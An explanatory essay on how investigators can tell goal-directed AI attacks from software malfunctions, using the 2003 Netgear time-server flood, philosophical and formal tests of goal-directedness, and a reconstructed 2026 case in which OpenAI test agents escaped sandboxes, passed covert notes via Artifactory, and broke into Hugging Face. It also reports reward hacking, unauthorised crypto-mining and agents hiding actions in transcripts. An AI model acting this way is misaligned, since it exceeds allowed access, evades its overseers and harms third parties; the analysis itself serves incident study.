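# Telling a goal-directed AI attack from a software malfunction by its behavior

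## What separates a goal-directed attack from a malfunction?

When a computer system does damage, investigators have to find out whether someone attacked it or something in it broke, and AI has made this harder. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps, for example to run code, open files, or send requests to other machines. An agent can do harm because the software around it failed, because it misread its situation, or because the harmful step got it closer to some result. A goal-directed attack is harmful action that a system selects because it leads to some outcome, whether that outcome is a goal a person assigned or one of the system's own. A malfunction is harmful behavior that no goal explains.

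Investigators can seldom inspect a system's goals directly, so they look for signatures, which are observable patterns of behavior that count as evidence that the system was pursuing a goal. The usual candidates are persistence after being blocked, adaptation to obstacles, acquisition of resources beyond what the task requires, preparation for later steps, and concealment. Ordinary malfunctions can also produce most of these patterns. Such malfunctions are called look-alike faults, and a signature is weak evidence if its look-alikes are common.

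A flood of requests at an American university, long before AI agents existed, shows how hard it can be to tell an attack from a malfunction. On the morning of May 14, 2003, traffic into the University of Wisconsin–Madison rose far above its usual peak of about 40,000 packets per second. By 11 a.m. the network staff had traced the surge to requests for the time of day, sent to the university's public time server, and had blocked them upstream. According to the university's *Flawed Routers Flood University of Wisconsin Internet Time Server* (2003), the staff assumed it was a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a machine with traffic to put it out of action. The requests appeared to come from many places, yet all carried the same port number, 23457, which looked hand-picked. The staff pictured a naive attacker who was forging addresses and would get bored within hours. A month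 later the requests were still arriving, at more than 250,000 packets per second and rising.

Suppose an investigator knows only that someone cut off access to a server and that the requests continued and increased. A determined attacker could have caused this, but so could a badly written program or a group of machines triggering errors in one another. An AI agent could also have caused it, either because it didn't understand that the server was off limits or because it understood and continued anyway.

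### Five explanations

The Wisconsin flood turned out to be a **fixed software fault**, the simplest of the candidate explanations. The staff let a trickle of the traffic through and found well-formed requests from real addresses, many of them repeating about once per second. Colleagues at two other universities traced two of the sources to home routers made by Netgear. The routers' code contained the address of the Wisconsin server and the number 23457. It instructed the routers to request the time every second until they received an answer, and then at intervals of between a minute and a day. Blocking the requests, which might have discouraged an attacker, therefore kept the routers sending at their fastest rate. Netgear reported making 707,147 of the affected products. *The Rising Tide* describes a similar case from October 2002, when a clock-setting program called Tardis overwhelmed a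 web server at Trinity College Dublin with about 420 requests per second.

An **error cascade** is a failure in which one component's error triggers errors in others, often with feedback that sustains it. For example, when an overloaded server responds late, its clients time out and resend their requests, which slows the server further and causes more clients to resend. Each client follows a sensible rule, but the failure can grow and spread in a way that looks like escalation. AI agents can also cause a cascade when one writes something false into a shared file and the others act on it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a related category, "structural risks", as harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organizations or AI systems and that no change to any one of them would have prevented. This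 category is broader because it also includes bad incentives and culture.

A **confused agent** does harm because it misunderstands something, forgets instructions or holds false beliefs about its situation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts such errors by where they arise. The agent may overlook an input, fail to see what the input means for the task, choose a bad action, or carry out a good one badly. In one of the paper's examples, an agent with remote access to a user's computer modified the system until the machine was unusable. A confused agent is harder to tell from an attacker than a router is, because each of its steps may be an intelligent response to a situation that does not exist.

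Shah and colleagues distinguish mistakes from misalignment by what the AI system knows. A system running a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a line without being aware that the line needs maintenance, whereas a system is misaligned if it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. This distinction is reasonable but hard to apply, since they acknowledge using "know" very broadly. They also restrict mistakes to short sequences of outputs, so it is unclear how to classify an agent that stays confused for hundreds of steps.

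One can at least measure how consistent an agent's errors are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task again and again, usually at least 30 times, and split the total error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that recurs from run to run, as it would if the model were steadily pursuing the wrong thing, and variance is the part that changes. Incoherence is the variance as a share of the total error, so 0 means the model always fails in the same way and 1 means it never does. On science questions, programming tasks and safety questionnaires, failures became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted. That is some reason, though not a strong one, to take confusion seriously when a long agent run ends in damage. The models tested (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family) are well behind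 current ones, and a single incident gives an investigator one run, not thirty. Consistent failures are evidence against random error, but they don't rule out systematic confusion, because a stable misreading of the instructions would show up as bias, just as a wrong goal would.

An **agent pursuing its assigned task by forbidden means** is neither broken nor confused. The most common form is reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 intrusion at the AI hosting company Hugging Face gives an example from training. An agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It found a way into the environment that held the original, copied it exactly, and received a reward, which reinforced the behavior. The intrusion itself also fits this category, because OpenAI's agents broke into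 Hugging Face while trying to pass a cybersecurity test. They first had to get out of their sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems.

The remaining possibility is an **agent pursuing an aim of its own**, one that nobody assigned. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) reserves the word "scheming" for the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, and distinguishes a single action against the user's wishes from a series of steps toward an objective the user does not share. Only the series offers much evidence of a goal. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports a possible instance, in which an agent model called ROME, during training, opened a connection to an outside machine and used training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. Its assigned tasks neither included nor required these actions. Showing that an action served some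 other goal is harder than showing that it did not serve the assigned task, and the paper leaves open whether mining was ROME's goal, describing the behavior as an instrumental side effect of training with tools.

### Purpose, and whose purpose

Investigators use signatures to distinguish purposeful behavior from malfunctions, but signatures can't show whether an agent is pursuing an assigned task or a private aim. An agent that steals a password to pass a test and one that steals a password to escape its developer will both keep trying, change tactics and perhaps hide what they did, because both choose actions by their expected results. The two differ in who set the goal, and investigators need the agent's instructions to find that out.

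A human attacker would show the same signatures. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says that the speed and autonomy of the operator, "human or model", were new in the Hugging Face intrusion, but the moves were not. Evidence of purpose in a log is therefore evidence that someone or something had a goal. Investigators need separate evidence to tie that goal to an AI system and to rule out a person who gave the system its orders.

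The words "intentional" and "unintentional" can be confusing here because the field already uses them to describe what people intended. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) divides incidents this way, based on the intentions of developers, deployers, users and outside attackers. If an agent broke into a company to pass a test, the incident would presumably count as unintentional, since no person wanted the break-in. OpenAI does call its agents' actions unintended, even though they were goal-directed. Hoffmann also warns that intentionality is a spectrum, with negligence and recklessness in the middle, and that outsiders often lack the information to place a case on it. In doubtful cases, Hoffmann assumes the harm was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

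### How much a signature is worth

The standard way to distinguish a goal-directed attack from a malfunction is to calculate a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing a pattern of behavior if the system was pursuing a goal, divided by the probability of seeing it if the system was only malfunctioning.

likelihood ratio = P(pattern | goal) ÷ P(pattern | malfunction)

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that 80% of goal-directed attacks persist after being blocked and 20% of malfunctions do. Persistence is then four times as likely in an attack as in a malfunction (0.80 ÷ 0.20 = 4). If closer study shows that 60% of malfunctions persist, the ratio drops to about 1.3 (0.80 ÷ 0.60). That makes persistence weak evidence of an attack, since a ratio of 1 would make it no evidence at all. The ratio fell only because the estimate for malfunctions rose, so anyone who proposes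 a behavioral signature of an attack should spend more time studying malfunctions than attackers.

The same figures can be used to measure how strongly the absence of persistence counts against a goal-directed attack. In the first set, 20% of attacks and 80% of malfunctions lack persistence, a ratio of 0.25. In the second set, the figures are 20% and 40%, a ratio of 0.5. There, the absence of persistence halves the odds that the incident was goal-directed, whereas its presence raises them by only a third, so absence can be stronger evidence than presence.

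The denominator of the ratio averages the probability of the pattern over very different faults, so local knowledge can change it considerably. An investigator who knew that the network was full of routers that repeat a request until they get an answer would put the probability of persistence, given that fault, close to 100%. The ratio of attack to router fault is then about 0.8, which makes continued requests slight evidence for the router fault over an attack. The investigator also needs a prior probability, because the ratio only multiplies the prior odds. A ratio of 4 raises a 10% prior probability of an attack to about 31%, and a ratio of 1.3 raises it to about 13%.

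There is little reliable data on how often these signatures appear in attacks and in malfunctions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,200 cases, depends on journalism, and Hoffmann cautions that its mix of incidents may not match what happens in the world. Ezell and colleagues add that such databases generally lack the logs needed to establish a cause. Shaffer Shane and colleagues instead used transcripts, which record an agent's actions during a run, their results and sometimes the agent's written reasoning. They identified 698 incidents related to scheming in more than 183,000 transcripts of AI sessions that users had posted on X. But they had searched with terms related to scheming, so their count cannot show how often an ordinary malfunction looks the same. For now, any likelihood ratio given for one of these signatures is based on judgment.

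### Three observers

The judgment depends on which records the investigator holds. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, work through a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorized transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted document store, malicious instructions hidden in an input, a model update or a weak permission check. An outside regulator sees only the assistant's inputs and outputs. The firm has its logs, its prompts and a trace of each tool the assistant used, while the company that supplied the model can examine the model itself and its training data. The three may legitimately reach different conclusions about the same incident, with different degrees of confidence.

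When an agent attacks someone else's systems, the corresponding observers are the victim, the operator and the developer.

The victim has network logs and any traces the intruder left on the victim's machines, and this evidence can be plentiful. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events, from which the company concluded that an autonomous agent system had run the whole intrusion. The company could not tell which model the agents used, and it reported the intrusion to law enforcement, as it would have if the intruder had been human. The recorded events were good evidence that the intrusion had a purpose, but they did not show what that purpose was.

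An agent's operator has system logs that connect an action to a process, an account and a time. ROME's operators first learned of its behavior from firewall alerts, which they took for a misconfigured network or an outside break-in. After matching the alert times against their system and training records, they saw that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. However, system logs can mislead because they cover only the operator's own systems. On July 19, 2026, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual account activity connected with a test run. Nothing then suggested a link to Hugging Face, which had announced its break-in three days earlier. The link emerged the next day, after OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and the two companies compared their findings.

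The developer can add transcripts and the instructions the agent received, which are the most direct evidence of whether an agent was confused and whose aim it was serving. (One company may be both operator and developer, as OpenAI was.) Outside researchers examined about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and found agents that recognized the attack as out of scope and joined it anyway. This is strong evidence against simple misunderstanding, and network logs could not have provided it.

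Even so, transcripts do not reliably show an agent's goal. About 7% of those METR evaluated contained passages where the agents had successfully disguised what they were doing, and the collection missed some of the activity. Ezell and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning does not always match the reasoning that produced its actions. They also note that developers have poor incentives to share some of what they find, so a victim may have to argue about the agent's purpose from its behavior alone.

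## By what tests can behavior alone reveal a goal?

An investigator who has only logs faces much the same problem as a biologist watching an animal, and philosophers and engineers have worked on it since the 1940s. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed classifying behavior by an object's inputs and outputs, leaving aside its inner structure. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

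"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" counts behavior as purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed toward a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to another object or event. A clock fails this test because its movement is orderly but heads toward no final condition. A target-seeking torpedo passes. It works by negative feedback, using signals from the target to keep correcting its course and reduce its error. Positive feedback adds to the original signal and does not correct errors.

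This gives an investigator a first way to tell purpose from an error cascade. In a cascade of resent requests, the feedback is positive, and the traffic grows without bringing anything closer to an end state. But a system with a goal can also look like a runaway fault. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that follows a moving light but overshoots with each correction, so that it swings more and more widely and misses. They compare it to a patient with a damaged cerebellum who spills a glass of water while bringing it to the mouth.

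### Persistence and plasticity

Later philosophers looked for signs of a goal that did not depend on any particular mechanism. Richard Braithwaite proposed plasticity in 1947, and Ernest Nagel later paired it with persistence. Kodaj (2023), in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, explains both with a rat in a maze that has food at the center. The rat's behavior is plastic because it reaches the food from many starting points, and persistent because it finds another way when someone blocks a passage. Kodaj proposes that to have a goal is to have a plastic and persistent disposition to reach some state.

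Nagel uses "persistence" in a stricter sense than the ordinary one. A system is persistent only if it adjusts what it does to make up for an obstacle, which security analysts would call adaptation. The Wisconsin routers kept sending the same request to the same address after the staff blocked them, so they were not persistent in Nagel's sense.

The standard objection to behavioral tests for goals is a marble in a bowl, which settles at the bottom wherever it is released and returns there if knocked aside. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau argues that such cases defeat every attempt to define a goal in purely physical terms. Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring that independent variables govern the system. Bedau answers with a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Two independent variables govern this pendulum, but it still has no goal.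 A stricter version of the test requires two independent forces that restore the system to its state, and Bedau's pendulum passes it once the bob is steel and there is a magnet underneath. Requiring the forces to work in coordination excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes Nagel's own model of a goal-directed system, the kidneys and muscles that together keep the water in a mammal's blood at about 90%.

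Kodaj's simpler reply is that if the bowl had barriers inside it, like a maze, the marble would get stuck on the way down, whereas the rat would go around them. This seems right, though some obstacles are more informative than others. A marble can roll past a narrow peg, but it cannot climb out of a dead end, because it would first have to move away from the bottom. A detour is therefore better evidence of a goal when it first increases the distance to the supposed goal.

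A thermostat is a harder case. It uses negative feedback to return a room to the set temperature from many starting temperatures, and it makes up for an open window. We can accept that it has a goal, but then having a goal does little to set a system apart. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that Nagel and his contemporaries assumed they knew which systems had goals and tested their definitions against those judgments. Nagel himself had doubts in 1961. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, quotes his observation that people have reclassified some systems as having no goal once they understood the mechanism. The same happened at Wisconsin, where engineers dropped the idea of a naive attacker once they had read the routers' code.

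### When a goal predicts better

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that an observer is justified in attributing a goal to a system when doing so helps predict what it will do. He avoided the question of which systems really have goals. An observer who takes what Dennett called the "intentional stance" treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and works out what such an agent would do. The "physical stance" instead involves predicting from the laws of physics and what the system is made of.

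*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares mechanical and goal-based descriptions of three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict the curved path of a falling stone, which a desire to reach the ground would not explain. A thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating when the temperature is too low" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The third example is a game-playing computer, for which the paper uses the network that picks moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

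By this standard, it isn't useful to attribute a goal to the Netgear routers. "Send a request every second until an answer comes" is as short as "it wants to know the time", and it predicts more, for instance that a router will never try a different server. But which stance predicts better depends on what the observer knows, and the staff at Wisconsin did not have the first description in May 2003.

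### Disturbing a quantity to see whether the system resists

In William T. Powers's perceptual control theory, a living thing acts to keep some quantity it perceives near a preferred value. The theory's test for the controlled variable starts with a guess about which quantity that is. The experimenter works out how far a disturbance would move the quantity if nothing opposed it, then applies the disturbance and measures the result. If opening a window should cool a room by eight degrees and the room cools by one, something is opposing the change. The experimenter then checks that the system's own actions are limiting the change, and that they no longer do so when the system can't sense the quantity. Finally, the experimenter tests rival guesses, because quantities often change together.

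This test excludes the marble. A marble under steady pressure moves as far up the side as physics predicts and stays there until the pressure ends. A thermostat uses energy from a furnace to oppose the cold while the window is still open. The test does not exclude the thermostat, but it identifies the quantity the thermostat controls.

Identifying the quantity a system keeps constant can be more useful than deciding whether it "really" has a goal. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth over the day. Experiments with artificial light can show that the plankton are keeping the light around them roughly constant. Wright thought they benefit from this through a steady oxygen supply, while Okasha thinks it more likely that they avoid predators. The test shows what a system responds to, which may differ from what its behavior achieves.

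At Wisconsin, the test would have separated the two main hypotheses. If the staff had added enough capacity to answer every request, an attacker who wanted the server out of action would have had a reason to send more requests. The routers would have sent fewer, because they send requests less often after getting an answer. They were controlling whether they had a recent answer, and the load on the server was a side effect.

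### Comparing an agent with a device

Three more recent tests turn these ideas into mathematics. Orseau and colleagues start from Dennett's two stances and use Bayes' rule to compare them. They describe a "device" by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by a goal and a tendency to choose the best action for reaching it. Let x be the system's inputs and y its outputs. The probability of the outputs under each description is a weighted average over all the devices or all the goals on a list:

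M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d · d(y | x)

M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u · π_u(y | x)

Here w_d and w_u are the prior weights of each device d and each goal u, and π_u is the behavior of an approximately rational agent with that goal. If the two descriptions start out equally probable, then

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) ÷ (M_d(y | x) + M_g(y | x))

The ratio M_g ÷ M_d is a likelihood ratio in which devices take the place of malfunctions. Computing the weighted averages for such a ratio requires a list of possible goals, a list of possible faults and a weight for each item.

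The researchers tried the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. An agent would have one of four goals, each to reach a different balloon. A device would follow a fixed rule that chose its next move from its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. There are 4²⁴ such rules, more than 100 trillion. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favor of an agent. The method still classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, so the method tolerates clumsiness. It classified running in circles and turning at every wall as the work of a device.

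Two results show how much depends on the lists. In one run the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The method gave a higher probability to an agent if it allowed for changes of goal, and to a device if it did not. When the triangle moved at random, the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device. The formula allows only these two options, and the device description predicted the random moves slightly better, though neither predicted them well.

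### Comparing a goal with chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. One begins with a utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome and represents the supposed goal. For every average level of utility that the system could attain, one finds the most random behavior that attains it. This produces a set of model agents, from hopeless to perfect, that assume nothing beyond the goal and a level of skill. MEG is the score of the model that best predicts the system's actual behavior π:

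MEG_U(π) = max over π^maxent of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π^maxent(D | Pa_D) − log(1 ÷ |dom(D)|) ) ]

D stands for each decision, Pa_D for what the system can observe when it decides, and |dom(D)| for the number of options. E_π is an average over the system's actual behavior. The first logarithm measures how well the model predicts the choice, and the second, which is subtracted, is the score of a random guess.

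Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best model of the mouse also gives an 80% probability of going toward the cheese. The model's average score is −0.50 and random guessing scores −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. So does a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because MEG measures how strongly behavior depends on an outcome, regardless of whether the mouse seeks or avoids it.

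The measure is useful to an investigator because it is zero for any outcome the system cannot affect and lower for easy goals. In a test on a small grid, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target area and found that a perfect player's score fell, because more ways of moving would have succeeded anyway. By the same reasoning, an intruder who reaches one particular file among millions gives better evidence of a goal than one who reaches just any file.

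MEG, however, makes the wrong comparison for telling an attack from a malfunction. It measures the evidence that a program is pursuing a goal rather than behaving randomly, but most software faults are not random. A broken program that does the same thing each time can get a high score for whatever outcome it happens to produce.

### Asking whether the choice would change

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define an outcome as intended if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also guaranteed the outcome. In one example, Bob burns down a garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to light the fire if the insurance company were going to pay anyway. The loss of the car was a side effect, because he would still light the fire if something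 else were going to destroy the car.

The central condition of the formal definition is

E_π[ Σ U ] ≤ E_π̂[ Σ U_{Y_π|W} ]

The left side is the utility the agent expects from what it actually does, π. The right side is the utility it would expect from an alternative, π̂, if the outcomes Y were held at the values they take under π, in the circumstances W. When the inequality holds, π was preferable to the alternative because it brought about Y. Y and W must also contain nothing superfluous, which excludes side effects. The definition allows for several reasons at once, as when someone gives to charity to help people, impress friends and save tax, but would not give for any one of these reasons alone. Steps toward a goal also count as intended, so a robot that must get coffee beans to make coffee intends to get the beans.

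Outsiders can rarely observe a system's utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioral version. The investigator fixes the outcome in advance and checks whether the system's behavior changes. If it does, the system intended the outcome. This version agrees exactly with the one based on utilities only for a system that makes the best choice in all circumstances and changes its usual behavior only when it gains by doing so.

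In the standard levels of the video game CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right, and an AI player trained on them learns to run there and collect it. When researchers put the coin directly in front of this player, it ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, so collecting the coin had never been its goal. A player trained with coins in many places stopped running to the end when a coin was in front of it. The two players would have been hard to tell apart on the standard levels.

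The behavioral version is one form of a more general **counterfactual test** of whether the behavior would have been different if the supposed goal had already been achieved, been out of reach, or been somewhere else. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of agency on a related idea from Kenton and colleagues, that an agent is a system that would act differently if it knew its actions had different effects. Thermostats pass the counterfactual test. The Netgear routers also pass if the supposed goal is to get an answer, but fail if it is to put the server out of action, so an investigator has to specify which outcome is being tested.

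### A blocked path

An invented example shows how the tests can give conflicting results. A machine starts at the left end of the middle row in a grid of three rows and five columns, and a charger is at the right end of the same row. Normally the machine moves right four times and docks. When someone puts a crate on the middle square, the machine moves right, goes up a row, moves right three times, goes down and docks. It seems both persistent and plastic with respect to the charger.

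The method of Orseau and colleagues can be applied by hand. For a device, each situation the machine meets contributes a factor of

(A − 1)! × Π_i T_i! ÷ (T + A − 1)!

where A is the number of possible moves (four), T is how often the situation arose, and T_i is how often the machine responded with move i. Assume that the machine starts out facing right.

| Last move | Square ahead | What the machine did | Factor |
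|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Empty | Right, three times | 1/20 |
| Right | Crate or edge | Up once, down once | 1/20 |
| Up | Edge | Right, once | 1/4 |

Multiplying the factors gives the device description a probability of 1/1,600. Every move the machine made was among the best available to an agent heading to the charger, so for that description the formula divides 1 by the number of equally good moves at each step (3, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 1), and then by the number of steps plus one. The result is 1/84, so the odds are about 19 to 1 in favor of an agent.

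Suppose the investigator had thought of four possible goals, all equally likely, and the other three explain none of the path. The odds drop to a little under 5 to 1. Or suppose there is only the one goal, but the investigator knows of a fault that makes these machines go right if they can, up if they can't, and down if they can do neither. That rule involves no charger, yet it produces exactly the same path. Giving it a prior weight of 1% among the devices lowers the odds from 19 to 1 to about 1.1 to 1.

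MEG can distinguish the faulty machine from one that seeks the charger only if someone moves the charger. Suppose the investigator leaves the crate in place, puts the charger at random in the top or bottom right corner, and records which way the machine turns at the crate. The goal being tested is to take the shorter way round. A machine that always turns toward the charger scores 0.69. The faulty machine always turns toward the top, which is the shorter way half the time, and scores 0. If the charger had stayed in the top corner, both machines would have scored 0.69.

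To apply Ward and colleagues' test, the investigator fully charges the battery before the machine starts. A machine whose only goal is to be charged then has no reason to move, while a faulty one still goes round the crate. If the machine sets off anyway, it might have another reason for visiting the charger, so this result is evidence against the charging goal but does not rule out others.

### What a single incident does not supply

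In the grid, the investigator knew the possible goals. After an intrusion, investigators usually list them only once they have seen what the intruder did, which makes it easy to find a goal that fits. MacDermott and colleagues note that any behavior is perfectly suited to some sufficiently peculiar goal, and that every system with fixed responses is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions. They avoid this by measuring goal-directedness only toward outcomes, not actions. But the investigator chooses the outcomes, and the score may be misleadingly low if the one that mattered is left out.

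The tests also need a model of the environment. Orseau and colleagues had to work out the best move from every square for every goal. MEG requires running different behaviors in the environment and measuring the results, which no one can do with a company's network as it stood on the day of a break-in. Anyone who scores an agent's moves against the real network may also take an agent that is mistaken about the network for a broken device. Conversely, an accident can be taken for a deliberate act. Ward and colleagues describe Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car from nerves, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted this outcome, but he did not intend to bring it about in that way.

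Repeated trials are the hardest thing to replace. The victim of an intrusion cannot rerun it under different conditions, but a developer can run the same model again with something changed. Ward and colleagues did this with GPT-4, a model long since superseded. They told it to get the user to say "banana", and it kept hinting at yellow fruit until the user said the word, then stopped. When the user said "apple", it kept hinting.

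Another of their trials shows how such reruns can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive. When the user added that they already knew how to make it, and named the explosive, GPT-4 refused. Its behavior changed once the outcome was guaranteed, so, by the definition, it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may instead not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The added sentence was meant to change one fact about the situation, but it probably also changed the model's knowledge or priorities.

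A long intrusion can partly make up for the lack of trials, because conditions sometimes change without the investigator intervening. A password expires, or a file that the intruder seems to be looking for turns up on the first machine it searches. If the intruder stops searching once it finds the file, that is some evidence that the file was its goal, since a program that merely scans every machine would have continued. Investigators have to choose these events with care, because some changes, such as revoking a password, stop a faulty program and an attacker alike.

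## What did investigators see when AI agents broke into Hugging Face?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since late May. They noticed agents leaving notes for one another, then a scan of the internal network, then a server outage. They investigated the scan and the outage, and paused some tests for a few days after the outage. The agents reached the outside internet again within hours of the tests resuming.

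### Notes between agents

The trouble began with Artifactory, a program OpenAI used to store software packages internally. Agents in training and testing had limited internet access or none, so they got the packages they needed from Artifactory. Many agents shared one login, and Artifactory did not hide their activity from one another.

According to OpenAI, on May 8 an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that required online files it could not reach. Nobody had intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get to the internet through Artifactory, failed, and left a stray file behind. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file deliberately left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and eventually they were using Artifactory as a message board. The shared login let them write files, so they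 did not have to break into anything.

It is unclear exactly when this began. OpenAI staff traced it to May 7 in a talk at the Black Hat security conference (Forlini, 2026), but OpenAI's later timeline includes a file that agents wrote on April 20. An investigator could have learned very little from that file, since a failed test or a bug can also leave a file in the wrong place. A request addressed to other agents is much harder to explain as a malfunction.

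By May 26, agents had found a way to the internet through Artifactory, partly with information from the board. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents going online where OpenAI did not allow it. OpenAI does not say how the team interpreted this, but concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. On May 26, agents doing unrelated work used login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public to set up a repository and a relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence linking this activity to the July intrusion.

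### An alert and an outage

On June 26, agents gained administrator access to Artifactory and created accounts for themselves. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. The next day, a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, a systematic check of which services on a network accept connections. OpenAI's responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

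So the responders knew a good deal about what the agents were doing and still judged it tolerable. OpenAI does not explain the advice, but the reason may be that agents ordered to attack software produce traffic that looks like an attack, so a port sweep is weak evidence that they have gone beyond their orders. The message board was better evidence, because OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another.

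Late on July 4, Artifactory stopped working under the volume of the agents' activity. This looked like an ordinary overload, like the one the Netgear routers caused at Wisconsin, and the agents had no apparent reason to want it, since they were using Artifactory themselves. Responders investigating the outage the next day found an unauthorized account, unauthorized repositories, and add-on programs that could run commands on the server. The outage was a malfunction, but it was a side effect of goal-directed activity. An investigator who correctly blamed the outage on heavy traffic and looked no further would have missed the break-in.

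OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, started a rebuilt copy with the known weaknesses blocked, and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. These are the usual steps for a software vulnerability. They did not address the agents' habit of looking for vulnerabilities, and the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

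OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The earliest runs that METR later examined began at about 21:00 UTC that evening, and by 00:06 agents had reached an outside website. By the following evening, the agents had new message boards on the rebuilt server. OpenAI had trained the main model involved during the weeks when the first board was in use, so wiping the old messages may have done little to change what the model had learned.

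### The intrusion

On July 9 agents took over a sandbox that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base outside OpenAI. The next day they found working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early on July 11 an agent extracted confidential settings, including more credentials, from one of Hugging Face's servers. That afternoon agents ran their own commands on a Hugging Face machine for the first time. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access in several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. They downloaded private test data on July 12 and private source code early on July 13. Hugging Face shut them out later that day.

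OpenAI did not notice any of this while it was happening, but Hugging Face did, through a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security alerts and look for connections among them. The company then used AI agents to analyze the intruder's log. Commercial models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of attack commands, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines.

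In its July 16 disclosure, Hugging Face named no operator but blamed an autonomous agent system, citing many thousands of actions spread across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes and a command channel that moved itself between public web services. The system seemed to be built on a tool for security research. The number of actions is weak evidence of AI by itself, since a simple script can produce as many. The intruder's quick changes of approach are stronger evidence. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), and Hugging Face stressed how fast AI agents can replace a failed path with another. A simple script would repeat the failed step, and a human team would need longer to think of a new one.

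Hugging Face was less successful at guessing who was behind the attack. It suggested that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or an open model that had none. Either would suggest that a person had aimed the model at Hugging Face, but nobody had told the agents to attack it. Most of them ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face also wrote of separating real damage from "decoy activity", which implies that the intruder was trying to mislead investigators. Some of that activity may have been failed attempts, because METR later found very little reasoning about how to fool people.

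Hugging Face published a much longer technical timeline on July 27, which the software developer Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, recommended as a crash course in modern attack methods. It reconstructs about 17,600 actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters of related activity, from the early hours of July 9 to the afternoon of July 13. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the count for each day:

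| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Escaping the sandbox and setting up remote control |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's clusters |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Entering the internal network and source-code systems |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Removing data, keeping access and cleaning up |

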